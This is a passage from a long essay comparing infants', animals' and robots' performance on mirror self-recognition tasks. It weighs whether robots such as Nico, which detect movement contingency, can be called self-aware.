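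In the first experiment, the recording was of the previous infant, who had been watching the same kind of display, so the two pictures contained similar amounts of kicking. An infant could still have compared the screen with a direct view of its legs. In the later experiments, a tray and a large bib covered the legs, leaving only the feeling of movement to compare with the picture. In the third experiment, the second screen replayed the infant's own legs from a few minutes earlier, in the same clothes, so the infant could not tell the pictures apart by appearance.

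| Experiment | Infants | Own legs in view? | Recording | Share of looking time spent on the recording | Individual infants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, aged 5 months | yes | another infant | 65% | 16 looked longer at the recording |
| 2 | 20, aged 5 months | no | another infant | 66% | 17 looked longer at the recording |
| 3 | 20, aged 5 months | no | the same infant | 69% | 18 looked longer at the recording |
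| 4 | 29, aged 3 months | no | another infant | 47% | 12 spent over 60% on it, 14 under 40% |

In the first three experiments, 51 of 60 infants looked longer at the recording, perhaps because the live picture only repeated what they could already feel. This preference is good evidence that five-month-olds detect the match between felt and seen movement. Bahrick and Watson cautioned that the infants may have responded to the match without perceiving the legs in the live picture as their own.

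The direction of the preference is less certain. *Infants’ sense of self revisited* (2025) reports mixed evidence from two studies of whether six-month-olds prefer a delayed picture of their legs. *Maternal Interaction Relates to Neural Processing of Self‐Related Multisensory Information in 5‐Month‐Olds* (2025) reports that infants look longer at the live picture if their mothers respond to them more often. When infants differ in which screen they prefer, the group average can hide their ability to tell the screens apart. For example, if half the infants spend 70% of their looking time on one screen and the other half spend 70% on the other, the average is 50% for each screen.

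Watson had proposed that infants form their idea of other people from imperfect contingency. An infant's foot moves every time the infant kicks, but a mother smiles back only some of the time, and in her own way. Bahrick and Watson thought infants might therefore begin by attending to perfect matches, which identify their own bodies, and switch at about three months to imperfect ones, which usually come from other people. On this view, the three-month-olds split into two groups because some had switched and others had not.

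The evidence for the switch is thin, although the theory is attractive. Bahrick and Watson acknowledged that an infant who simply stares at the left-hand screen would also end up in one of the two groups. Swapping the pictures halfway through would have helped, since an infant interested in its own legs should follow them to the other screen.

### Dots and swapped legs

According to Stoytchev, Flom and Bahrick later put socks with luminous dots on five-month-olds and showed only the dots on the screen. The infants could still distinguish their own live movements from another infant's recorded ones. Stoytchev compared the dots to the coloured markers on his robot's arm.

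The comparison is fair in terms of input, but Stoytchev's program used only when each marker started to move, whereas the infants could also have used the direction, speed or force of a kick.

Infants probably use the direction of movement when they watch their own bodies. In 1995 Rochat and Morgan showed infants aged three to five months two live pictures of their own legs, one with left and right swapped. The timing was the same in both, yet the infants looked longer at the swapped legs and kicked more while watching them. The timing programs of Nico and Stoytchev's robot would have labelled both pictures "self". TIAGo comes closer to the infants because its program also checked the direction of movement.

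### The mark test, a year later

*How does the developing mind construct a self?* (Southgate, 2026) gives the usual figures for the mark test in Western countries. About half of children touch the mark by 18 months, and almost all do by 24 months.

Pass rates also depend on how the test is scored. Grosse Wiesmann, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy*, passed only infants who touched their face on or near the mark while looking in the mirror. Yeung, Askitis and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict*, also passed children who used their own name or a word such as "me". A robot that could speak but had no arms could pass only under the second rule.

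Experience can change the age at which toddlers pass the mirror test. In the experiment with vibrating discs, Lisa Chinn and her colleagues tested each toddler monthly until the child passed or reached 21 months. A control group had the same exposure to mirrors in the laboratory but no discs. UT Austin says the children who touched their faces more often passed about two months earlier than is typical.

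*Self-recognition* (2024), a commentary in *Current Biology*, credits the experiment with revealing "the perceptual-motor foundations of conceptual self-knowledge". That may be too strong, because the toddlers had practised something very close to the test, reaching for a spot on their face in front of a mirror. They may have become better at finding the spot without gaining a new idea of themselves. It would help to know whether they also began to say "me" or show embarrassment earlier than other children.

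Upbringing seems to matter too. Southgate notes that children in parts of Vanuatu and Congo pass later than Western children and also have a different experience of eye contact. She cites a finding that mutual eye contact at three months predicted passing at 18 to 20 months. Other researchers have found that children are more likely to pass if their mothers respond promptly to them or imitate them as infants. These are only correlations, but they suggest that "the level of an 18-month-old" is not a fixed standard for a robot to meet.

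### A sticker in an old recording

Children who pass the test with a mirror can still fail it with a recording. For *Self-Recognition in Young Children Using Delayed versus Live Feedback* (1996), Povinelli, Landau and Perilloux filmed 42 children aged two to four playing an unusual game while an experimenter secretly put a large sticker on each child's head. The children then watched the recording with the stickers still on their heads.

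Rochat (2003), in *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life*, summarises what Povinelli's group found. Children of three and under tended to reach for a sticker on themselves when they saw themselves live, but not when they saw a recording made three minutes earlier. One three-year-old who saw herself on television said that it was Jennifer, with a sticker, and then asked, "but why is she wearing my shirt?" Most children began calling the child on the screen "me", instead of using their own name, at about four.

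A follow-up compared a short delay with a very long one. According to Scientific American's *Are Very Young Children Stuck in the Perpetual Present?*, fewer than half of the three-year-olds reached for their heads after either delay. Nearly all the four- and five-year-olds did so after the short delay, but not after the long one. The older children evidently understood that a sticker in a recent recording might still be on their head, while one in an old recording probably wasn't.

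In 2006 Miyazaki and Hiraki found that a delay of only two seconds made the task harder for three-year-olds. Povinelli's explanation, that younger children do not yet connect a past self with the present one, does not account well for this. It seems more likely that three-year-olds still rely partly on seeing the image move when they do, a year or more after first passing the mirror test. Some may also be unsure how video works.

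Stoytchev's program would fail with the same delay. The arm on the television would start moving about three seconds after each command, well outside the program's time window, so the program would label the picture "other". If the program had instead learned its delay from the lagging picture, it would accept the picture and reject the real arm, an error no three-year-old makes about a hand. None of the robots' programs could judge, as the five-year-olds did, whether an old picture of oneself is still accurate.

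### Rochat's five levels

Rochat arranged these abilities into five levels of self-awareness, above a "level 0" at which a person or animal does not notice that a reflection is a reflection.

| Level | What the child can do | Approximate age | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Differentiation | Distinguish sensations from its own body from those with an outside cause | birth | Newborns turn towards a finger on the cheek more than towards their own hand |
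| 2. Situation | Relate its body to the things and people around it | 2 months | Infants copy the direction in which an adult sticks out their tongue |
| 3. Identification | Take a reflection to be "me" | 18 months | Children touch a sticker on their forehead |
| 4. Permanence | Recognise itself across time and changes of appearance | 3 to 4 years | Children reach for a sticker seen in a recent recording |
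| 5. Self-consciousness | Consider how other people see it | 4 to 5 years | Children understand that someone else can hold a false belief |

Rochat and Striano tested the step from the first level to the second with a pacifier that made sounds when an infant sucked on it. In one condition the pitch rose and fell with the pressure of the sucking, and in the other it varied at random. Two-month-olds sucked differently in the two conditions, but newborns did not. Rochat took this to mean that the older infants had begun to explore the effects of their own actions.

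He uses "self-awareness" to cover much more than thinking about oneself. The first two levels in his scheme are implicit, meaning they appear in how an infant perceives and acts. Only the third and higher levels involve an explicit idea of "me". A robot that detects contingency might therefore reach his level 1 without having any thoughts about itself.

The order of the levels is well supported at the lower end but less clear at the top. Children begin to look embarrassed in front of mirrors at about two. Rochat interprets this as an early awareness of how others see them, although he places level 5 two years later, and he admits that the connection is largely a mystery. He also suggests that adults constantly move between the levels, for instance when someone is startled by their reflection and briefly takes it for a stranger.

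### Where each robot fits

The robots can be compared with infants one ability at a time. The ages below are those at which infants show each ability, and they do not rate the robot as a whole.

| Robot | Cue used | Nearest infant ability | What the robot lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter's tortoises | Light from their own lamps | None | Any comparison of action and effect |
| Nico, 2004 and 2007 | Timing of movement | Telling live legs from recorded ones, 5 months | Use of direction; a link between the image and the real arm |
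| Stoytchev's arm | Timing of marker movements | Telling live dots from recorded ones, 5 months | Use of direction; a way to find its body without markers |
| Nico, 2012 | Position of a marked hand | Using a mirror to find a real object | A way to decide whose hand it was |
| Takeno's robots | Agreement between broad types of movement | Telling live legs from recorded ones, 5 months | A learned delay; a detailed record of movement |
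| Zeng's three robots | Angle of arm movements | Noticing the direction of leg movements, 3 to 5 months | A test against an imitator; a link to touch |
| TIAGo | Position and direction of its hand | Noticing the direction of leg movements, 3 to 5 months | A memory of its face; a link between the image and its head |
| Chen's humanoid | Fit between joint angles and a body's outline | Matching felt to seen movement, 5 months | Use of timing |
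| The Nao that reached for a mark | Learned appearance of its face | Touching a mark, about 18 months | A check that the face was its own; a motive |
| Cogito | Two matching waves and a set of premises | Touching a mark, about 18 months | Learning; a way to correct a false match |
| Pepper | Sensor readings turned into words | Naming itself in a mirror, about 2 years | Language learned from its own experience |
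| The three Naos | Their own voices | Sensing its own crying, from birth | A demonstrated way to tell its voice from another robot's |
| Robots run by language models | Camera images and general knowledge | Naming itself in a mirror, about 2 years | A sense of its joints; practice in moving its body |

Most of the robots match an ability that infants show either in their first six months or in their second year. Infants progress from the earlier ability to the later one as they grow, but no robot in the table made that progression.

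Roboticists have also tried using touch. When an infant's hand touches its cheek, both the hand and the cheek feel it, and Rochat thinks this "double touch" helps newborns distinguish their own bodies from other things. Stoytchev mentions a group that used the same signal to help a robot detect its body. The signal requires no camera or mirror, and no outside object can produce it.

### Nico as a four-month-old

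Michel, Gold and Scassellati predicted in 2004 that a better version of Nico would match a four-month-old. The 2007 version made no mistakes in telling its reflection from a person. Rochat describes a similar experiment in which he and Striano showed four- and seven-month-olds either themselves live on television or an adult copying them. The infants' smiling, vocalising and gaze differed between the two cases.

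On that narrow task the prediction seems reasonable, but the two results are hard to compare. An adult's face looks very different from an infant's, so the infants may have used appearance, which Nico did not. Nico was well behind infants in other ways. By three to five months infants notice which way their legs move, and from about four months they reach for things and take account of their own balance. Rochat and his colleagues found that infants reached less often when they had weights on their wrists, although they could still move their arms easily. Nico had no comparable information about what its body could do.

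Nico's perfect score does not mean that it did better than the five-month-olds in Bahrick and Watson's first experiment, 16 out of 20 of whom preferred the recording. The infants could not say which legs were theirs, so the experiment relied on their preferences. An infant who recognised the live legs but had no preference between the pictures would have counted against the result, whereas Nico had to give a label every time.

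### Whether infants are a good yardstick

Even if Nico and an infant got the same score, they could have reached it differently. An experimenter could learn more by changing the picture in the same ways for both and comparing their mistakes. The changes could include swapping left and right, adding half a second of delay, or showing the legs moving at half their real speed. If both failed on the same changes, they would more likely be using the same cues. Rochat and Morgan's result already suggests one difference between infants and Nico.

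Rochat's levels are also hard to apply to robots because they describe the order in which abilities appear in children. A child who touches a mark has almost certainly spent more than a year detecting contingencies, so an observer can infer the earlier abilities from the later one. An observer can't make the same inference about a robot. The Nao reached for a mark on its face, which is typical of level 3, but its program could not check whether the image moved when it did, which infants can do at level 1. Calling it "as advanced as an 18-month-old" would credit it with abilities it lacked.

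Psychologists also disagree about what changes in the second year. Rochat thinks children form an explicit idea of "me" at about the age when they begin to use language to contrast themselves with others. Hoffmann and colleagues consider passing the mark test a fairly low-level milestone in the development of self-knowledge. They cite the primatologist Frans de Waal, who argues that self-awareness develops gradually. *What is special about our own face?*, a commentary on research into face recognition, likewise notes that many psychologists and philosophers reject measuring self-consciousness with a yes-or-no task.

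Southgate agrees with Rochat that a concept of self emerges, but objects that his account has no mechanism for producing it. In the mechanism she proposes, eye contact changes an infant's heart rate, and the infant comes to associate being looked at with a feeling in its own body. By the end of the first year, infants also expect a person's gaze to have a target. When somebody looks straight at them, they search for the target, and the bodily feeling serves as one. She thinks the concept of "me" begins this way. Each step has some experimental support, but the connection between the steps is still a hypothesis.

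Some evidence suggests that more than skill with mirrors changes when children begin to pass the mark test. Southgate and her colleagues found that 18-month-olds who passed were better at remembering objects assigned to themselves, while those who failed were better at remembering objects assigned to someone else. The children who passed also showed signs of conflict when their own view of a situation differed from another person's. General cognitive development did not explain either result. These findings are correlations, so they do not establish that a new self-concept enables a child to touch the mark.

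The answer affects how useful it is to compare the Nao's reach with a child's. If children pass mainly because they have learned to match places in the mirror to places on their face, the Nao performed a simplified version of the same task, and a robot with sensitive skin could come closer. If they pass because they have formed a concept of themselves, the Nao reproduced the child's reach without having such a concept.

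## Whether detecting contingency amounts to self-awareness

Psychologists cannot inspect whatever makes a child reach for a mark, but engineers know how their robots work, so critics can argue directly from the program. The argument against calling a robot like Nico self-aware has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The robot labels its reflection "self" by tracking a correlation between its commands and the movement in the image.
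2. Self-awareness requires taking oneself as an object of thought.
3. A program can track this correlation without taking anything as an object of thought.
4. Therefore, labelling its reflection "self" does not show that the robot is self-aware.

The conclusion is only about evidence, since a robot could still be self-aware for reasons unrelated to the mirror.

Haikonen (2007), in *Reflections of Consciousness*, showed that very simple machinery can pass the mirror test, and argued that passing does not by itself demonstrate self-consciousness. He then outlined a more complex machine that would also pass and that, in his view, could be considered self-conscious. If he was right, two machines could behave identically at the mirror even though only one was self-conscious. Winfield (2012) imagined a robot that signals "that's me!" in front of a mirror, and similarly concluded that people should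 be sceptical of such claims and examine the robot's internal mechanisms.

### Robots that do not rely on movement

The claim about correlation is true of Nico in 2007 and Stoytchev's arm, and also of TIAGo and Zeng's robots, which tracked a more detailed correlation. *Building a robotic self* describes prediction error as the signal a robot needs to judge how likely it is to have generated a movement. A robot can make this judgement about what caused the movement without any further idea of who or what it is.

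The claim is false for several other robots. The Nao that reached for a mark compared its face with a learned picture, and Cogito used movement only as a premise in a proof. To extend the criticism to these robots, a critic has to replace "tracking a correlation" with what each robot computes, then ask whether that computation requires thinking about oneself.

Qbo, a small wheeled robot that the Spanish company TheCorpora showed in front of a mirror in 2011, learned its own appearance in the same way that it learned to name other objects people showed it. Its recognition of itself is therefore clearly not evidence of self-awareness. A robot taught like this would give the same label to a second Qbo or to a photograph of one, and it would apply the label for "me" to a different kind of object if its teacher had used that object to teach the label.

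Qbo's label therefore depended less on its own body than Nico's did. Nico stopped labelling an object "self" if the object no longer moved when the robot's motors ran, whereas nothing Qbo did with its body could have corrected a wrong label.

### Calling the category "class 2"

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned colleagues against naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. A programmer who calls a procedure "understand" may start to believe that it understands. McDermott recommended giving the procedure a meaningless name and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood.

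Nico would perform the same calculations if its "self" category were called "class 2". But a reader told that the moving patch in the mirror was probably in class 2 would be unlikely to wonder whether the robot was self-aware.

In *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons*, Epstein and Koerner (1986) made a similar complaint about psychologists. A psychologist sees a chimpanzee touch a mark, infers that it has a self-concept, and then uses the self-concept to explain the touch. Epstein and Koerner compared this to explaining a liquid's slow flow by its viscosity, which Newton had warned against because viscosity only describes the flow.

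The complaint that Gallup's self-concept is just a new name for touching a mark is fair if the touch is the only evidence for it. But the self-concept also leads to a prediction about other behaviour, which could turn out to be false. Gallup and colleagues argued that animals use knowledge of their own minds to work out what others know or want, so species that cannot recognise themselves should also lack intentional deception, sympathy and gratitude.

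McDermott's renaming method also has limits as a test, because it removes a bad reason for believing that a program is self-aware but gives no reason to believe that it isn't. Brain cells carry no labels, and renaming a region of someone's brain "class 2" would not make that person any less self-aware.

What else the system does with the category is more informative than the category's name. Nico did nothing further with its label. Chen's humanoid at least used the outlines it had picked out to guide its reach. If a robot also used the category to remember what it had done yesterday, plan what it would do tomorrow and correct its mistakes about itself, the category would be important even if it were called "class 2".

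A robot's appearance can influence people as much as its labels do. Epstein and Koerner suggested that nobody credits pigeons with a self-concept partly because a foot-high, armless bird is harder to see as a person than a chimpanzee is. Humanoid robots are easier to see that way. *When service robots look at themselves in the mirror* (2022), by the marketing researcher Magnus Söderlund, examines how people judge a robot that recognises itself. Such judgements matter to companies that want customers to like their robots, but they are evidence about the people judging rather than about the robot. Qbo would have looked just as self-aware to a viewer who did not know how it had learned its label.

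### What counts as thinking about oneself

Gallup and colleagues describe the simplest form of self-awareness as becoming the object of one's own attention, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. They point out that any animal looking into a mirror is literally attending to itself, including a monkey that threatens its reflection. But the monkey doesn't know that the animal it sees is itself. Similarly, John Perry followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket without knowing that he was the one leaving it.

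The roboticist Hod Lipson uses a much lower standard. Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022) quotes him as calling self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness". His group put a robot arm inside a circle of five video cameras and let it move freely for about three hours. A neural network learned how the arm's commands determined the space the arm occupied, with an error of about 1% of its workspace. The robot then used this model to reach for targets, avoid obstacles, and detect and compensate for damage.

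If Lipson's definition is right, self-awareness does not require thinking about oneself, and the argument that the robots lack it fails. But the disagreement is mostly about what "self-awareness" means. Someone who doubts that Lipson's arm thinks about itself can accept everything he reports about it, and Lipson called its self-awareness "trivial compared to that of humans".

Nico would hardly meet his definition either, because its 2007 program learned only a few probabilities, which are barely a model of a body. Lipson's arm had a far better model, but it did not have to distinguish itself from another robot. A machine can therefore pick out its reflection with almost no self-model, and having a good one does not mean it recognises itself.

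Boyle (2018) argues in *Mirror self-recognition and self-identification* that recognising oneself requires what she calls objective self-awareness, the capacity for first-person thoughts such as "that's me". On her account, self-recognition requires more than awareness of one's body but does not require awareness of one's own mind.

Thoughts about oneself based on a mirror image depend on identifying the image as one's own, so they can be about the wrong person. If I see spinach on someone's teeth in a crowded mirror and think "I have spinach on my teeth", I may be looking at someone else's face. I can't make this kind of mistake when I feel a toothache, because although I may be wrong about which tooth is causing it, I can't have mistaken someone else's toothache for mine.

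*How to grow a self* describes a similar step in infants. By the end of their first year, infants know that some things they see are parts of their own bodies and that others are living creatures. Several months later, they realise that something in a mirror can look like another person and yet be them. This discovery connects two things they already knew about separately.

TIAGo could also be wrong about whose hand it saw, but any program that sorts images can make mistakes. TIAGo had no separate representation of itself to connect with the figure in the mirror. Cogito comes closer to what Boyle describes, because its proof moves from "that figure has a splotch" to "I have a splotch". But Cogito's programmers supplied the symbol "I" and the rule that connects it to the reflection.

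Boyle's account makes the argument against the robots easier to assess, because a critic only has to show that Nico had no way to represent that the figure in the mirror and the robot moving the arm were the same. The argument doesn't depend on whether Nico had thoughts about its own thoughts, a standard that would be high for a toddler or a chimpanzee too.

### Gallup and Mitchell

Gallup might seem to reject the claim that a program can track the correlation without a self-concept. He argued in 1977 that a reflection and its owner are the same individual, so an animal that correctly infers whose reflection it sees must already have an identity of its own, which he defined as a sense of continuity over time and space. On this view, a chimpanzee already has a self-concept and uses the mirror to learn what it looks like.

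Nico shows a gap in this argument. It needed some information about itself to compare with the image in the mirror, and a record of when its motors were running was enough. The record was about Nico in that it came from Nico's joints, but the program did not represent it as belonging to anyone. Gallup is right that a system needs something of its own to match with the image, but this could be much less than a sense of identity.

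Gallup could reply that Nico only sorted images. In 1977 he distinguished receiving information from one's own body, which many animals do, from being conscious of oneself, and he would probably have put Nico with those animals. He could then accept the whole argument against the robots and still hold that chimpanzees do something more.

His best evidence that they do came from chimpanzees that had grown up alone. In a 1971 experiment, wild-born chimpanzees touched the marks 13.5 times as often as chimpanzees reared in isolation. Gallup's group then tested three more isolated chimpanzees, none of which recognised themselves, and housed two of them together for three months. Those two then showed early signs of recognition, but the one that stayed alone did not. Gallup thought this fitted the idea, from the sociologist Charles Cooley and the philosopher George Herbert Mead, that people form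 a concept of themselves by seeing themselves as others do.

Three animals is a very small sample, and Gallup acknowledged other explanations. Isolation might impair learning in general, or chimpanzees that had never met another chimpanzee might not find it strange that the one in the mirror only copied them. Epstein and Koerner added that a frightened animal would have trouble learning how a mirror works. They thought Gallup had dismissed these explanations too early, and they were probably right, because his results don't distinguish between the explanations.

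Robert Mitchell argued against Gallup's theory in *Kinesthetic-visual matching and the self-concept as explanations of mirror-self-recognition* (1997). He compared it with the theory that recognition depends on matching felt movement to seen movement, which he traced to Guillaume. He judged the matching theory coherent and its predictions reasonable and accurate, but concluded that Gallup's theory was incoherent and derived inaccurate predictions from inaccurate premises.

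Gallup's and Mitchell's theories partly overlap. In a footnote to his 1977 paper, Gallup wrote that self-recognition also requires a high degree of equivalence between the senses, which he noted had until recently been difficult to demonstrate in monkeys. So he accepted that an animal needs something like matching, but disagreed with Mitchell about whether it also needs a self-concept. Mitchell's earlier version of the matching theory also required the subject to understand that mirrors reflect what is in front of them. Nico had no such understanding, so its success supports only part of Mitchell's theory.

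According to *Multisensory integration and belief in the self*, macaques can acquire self-recognition through training and habituation. This is a difficulty for Gallup, who thought that monkeys fail mirror tests because they lack a sufficiently developed self-concept, and that a mirror can't supply one. Either the training gave the macaques a self-concept, or they learned to recognise themselves without one.

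### Pigeons with blue dots

The pigeons that Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner trained in 1981 responded to an actual mark, so they are a better test than Nico of how much an animal can do without a self-concept. Gallup and colleagues wrote that the researchers had trained the birds to peck the mark, which is the response the test measures, but Epstein's accounts of the training differ.

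According to Epstein and Koerner, the three pigeons each learned two skills over ten days. With no mirror, the researchers stuck blue dots on parts of the pigeon's body that it could see, and gave it food for pecking them. In separate sessions with a mirror, they flashed a blue dot on the wall or floor, and gave the pigeon food for turning round and pecking where the dot had been. The birds spent less than 15 hours with the mirror in all.

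The researchers tested each pigeon with a dot on its breast and a white bib round its neck. The pigeon could see the dot in the mirror when it stood upright, but the bib covered the dot as soon as it lowered its head. In three minutes with the mirror covered, none of the birds pecked at the dot. When the researchers uncovered the mirror, each bird began within seconds to bob and peck at the part of the bib over the dot. Three observers watching the videotapes counted 29 such responses from the three birds in three minutes, even though the birds got no food for responding. One bird also wore a bib with no dot underneath and made no such responses.

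In *On Pigeons and People*, Epstein (1981) stated that the birds had never been in front of a mirror with a dot on their bodies before the test. If so, Gallup and colleagues were wrong to say that the birds had learned the whole test response. But the birds had learned both halves of it, and combining them was a small step.

Epstein and Koerner pointed out that the pigeons responded more than ten times as often as Gallup's chimpanzees. The pigeons' 29 responses average about three per bird per minute, whereas the chimpanzees touched their marks four to ten times each in half an hour. The comparison is biased toward the pigeons, because ten days of training had taught them that pecking blue dots produces food. The chimpanzees had no such reason to keep touching the dye, and one touch was enough to investigate it.

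Some laboratories have found the result hard to repeat. One group gave up on one of its two birds after trying to train it for nearly a year. A member of that group later told Epstein that he did not doubt the original result. Another researcher succeeded with all four of his pigeons in 1984.

In their 1981 paper, quoted by Nautilus, the experimenters wrote that we "should not attribute this" to a pigeon's self-awareness. Epstein and Koerner thought the mirror test shows only whether a mirror image controls an animal's behaviour appropriately. The pigeon results support and extend the argument against the robots, because they show that an animal can pass something very close to the full mark test by combining two learned skills, neither of which requires it to think about itself.

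The pigeon experiments only partly support the claim that detecting contingency does not amount to self-awareness, since nobody knows everything that goes on in a pigeon. A critic can inspect Nico's program and confirm that it contains no self-representation, but for the pigeons, the lack of one is only the simplest explanation of their behavior.

### If matching is enough for robots

If a robot can pick out its reflection by matching movements, apes might pass the mirror test the same way, without self-awareness. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* reports that Alain Morin made this point about animals. Because the classic experiments did not rule out matching, he thinks they provide no conclusive evidence that any animal, including chimpanzees, is aware of its own mental states.

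A calculation with invented numbers shows what the robots contribute. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain ape has a self-concept. They also think that an ape with a self-concept would pass the mark test half the time, and one without would pass 5% of the time. If the ape passes, the probability that it has a self-concept rises to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%.

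Nico's success might convince someone that an animal can do most of what the test requires just by matching its own movements to those in the mirror, and that an ape without a self-concept would therefore pass 40% of the time. In that case, an ape's passing would raise the probability that it has a self-concept only to about 12%. If a robot is built to pass whether or not it has a self-concept, its passing doesn't change the probability that it has one.

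The robots therefore weaken the evidence from apes, but how much depends on whether an animal could do what the apes did just by matching its own movements to the image's. *Mirror Self-Recognition in Pigeons* (2021) suggests that it might not be able to. Untrained pigeons seem to detect that the image moves when they do, but apparently do not infer that the image is them. Detecting the match and understanding what it means may be separate abilities, and Nico had only the first.

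Apes also do more at a mirror than any robot that relied on matching. Gallup's chimpanzees used the mirror to clean their teeth and groom themselves before he marked them, and nobody had rewarded them for it. This doesn't prove that they had a self-concept. Epstein and Koerner suggested that a chimpanzee might first clean its teeth in front of a mirror by chance, then find that watching the image helped it dislodge food. But an explanation of the chimpanzees' behaviour has to account for the grooming and tooth-cleaning as well as the mark test, and Nico's program doesn't account for either.

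Photographs could help separate the explanations, because a still picture offers no movement to match. People recognise themselves in portraits from a mental image of their own face, and *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* argues that they do the same in mirrors. An ape that recognised itself in a photograph would be doing something that Nico could not. Even then, it might have learned its face by matching movements, and Qbo shows that a machine can correctly label a picture of itself without understanding the label.

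Gallup describes a chimpanzee called Vicki, whose trainers had taught her to sort photographs of people and animals into two piles. She put a photograph of herself with the people. She may have recognised herself and thought she was human, as Gallup half-seriously suggested, or she may just have noticed that chimpanzees look like people.

### Self-awareness by degrees

A defender of the robots can also reply that self-awareness comes in degrees, and that detecting contingency amounts to a low degree of it. In 1977, Gallup suggested that species may differ in how self-aware they are, that recognising oneself in a mirror requires a fairly high level of self-awareness, and that easier tests might reveal a lower level in monkeys.

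Self-recognition may appear in animals only above a certain level, in which case an animal that recognises itself must have reached that level. The same inference fails for robots, as it did with Rochat's levels, because an engineer can build the higher ability without the lower ones.

In an article for Robohub, Winfield suggested that a robot might be minimally self-aware if it monitored its own battery level and reacted appropriately when the level fell too low. By this standard, many mobile phones are minimally self-aware, since they monitor their batteries and dim their screens to save power. This is a reasonable use of the term in engineering, but anyone who adopts it concedes most of what critics of the robots want to say.

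He also argued that self-awareness, like intelligence, is not one thing that an animal or robot has more or less of, so no single test could measure it. The robots support his argument. Lipson's arm had the best model of its own shape, Nico could tell its movements from a person's, and Cogito had a symbol for itself. It is hard to say which was the most self-aware, and calling any one of these abilities "a small amount of self-awareness" adds nothing to a plain description of it.

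### What a mechanism could do and what it does

Even if a robot passed every test an ape can pass, this would show only that its mechanism could produce the behaviour, and apes might produce it in another way. Epstein, himself a programmer, raised this objection to computer models of the mind in 1981, writing that there is no limit to the number of different programs that could do the same job. He preferred pigeons because their bodies and evolutionary history have more in common with ours.

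The same caution applies to pigeons, as Epstein (1982) acknowledged in *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons*, an earlier talk with the same title as his chapter with Koerner. He said that the training that produces human-like behaviour in pigeons is not necessarily what produces it in people.

Showing that a mechanism could work is still useful because it refutes claims that something else is necessary, as the experiments with Nico did for the claim that social understanding is necessary. To find out what apes actually do, researchers need predictions that differ between theories.

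Gold and Scassellati suggested that some species fail the mirror test because their childhoods are too short for them to learn a complex enough model of their own movements. If so, species with longer childhoods should do better, but they also tend to have larger brains, which would make the result hard to interpret. Gold and Scassellati also noted that monkeys have mirror neurons but fail the test, so these cells can't be sufficient for recognition, even if they are necessary.

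Epstein and Koerner wrote that their explanation would become less credible if a child or chimpanzee passed the mark test even though it did not already touch spots on its body or had not learned how mirrors work. Such a subject would be hard to find, since nearly every child touches its own body long before it is old enough to pass.

An experiment with delayed video would be more practical. Researchers could secretly mark chimpanzees that already pass the mirror test, then show them video of themselves delayed by a second or two. A chimpanzee that relies on matching movements should fail to touch the mark, as many three-year-old children do, while one that knows its own face should still touch it.
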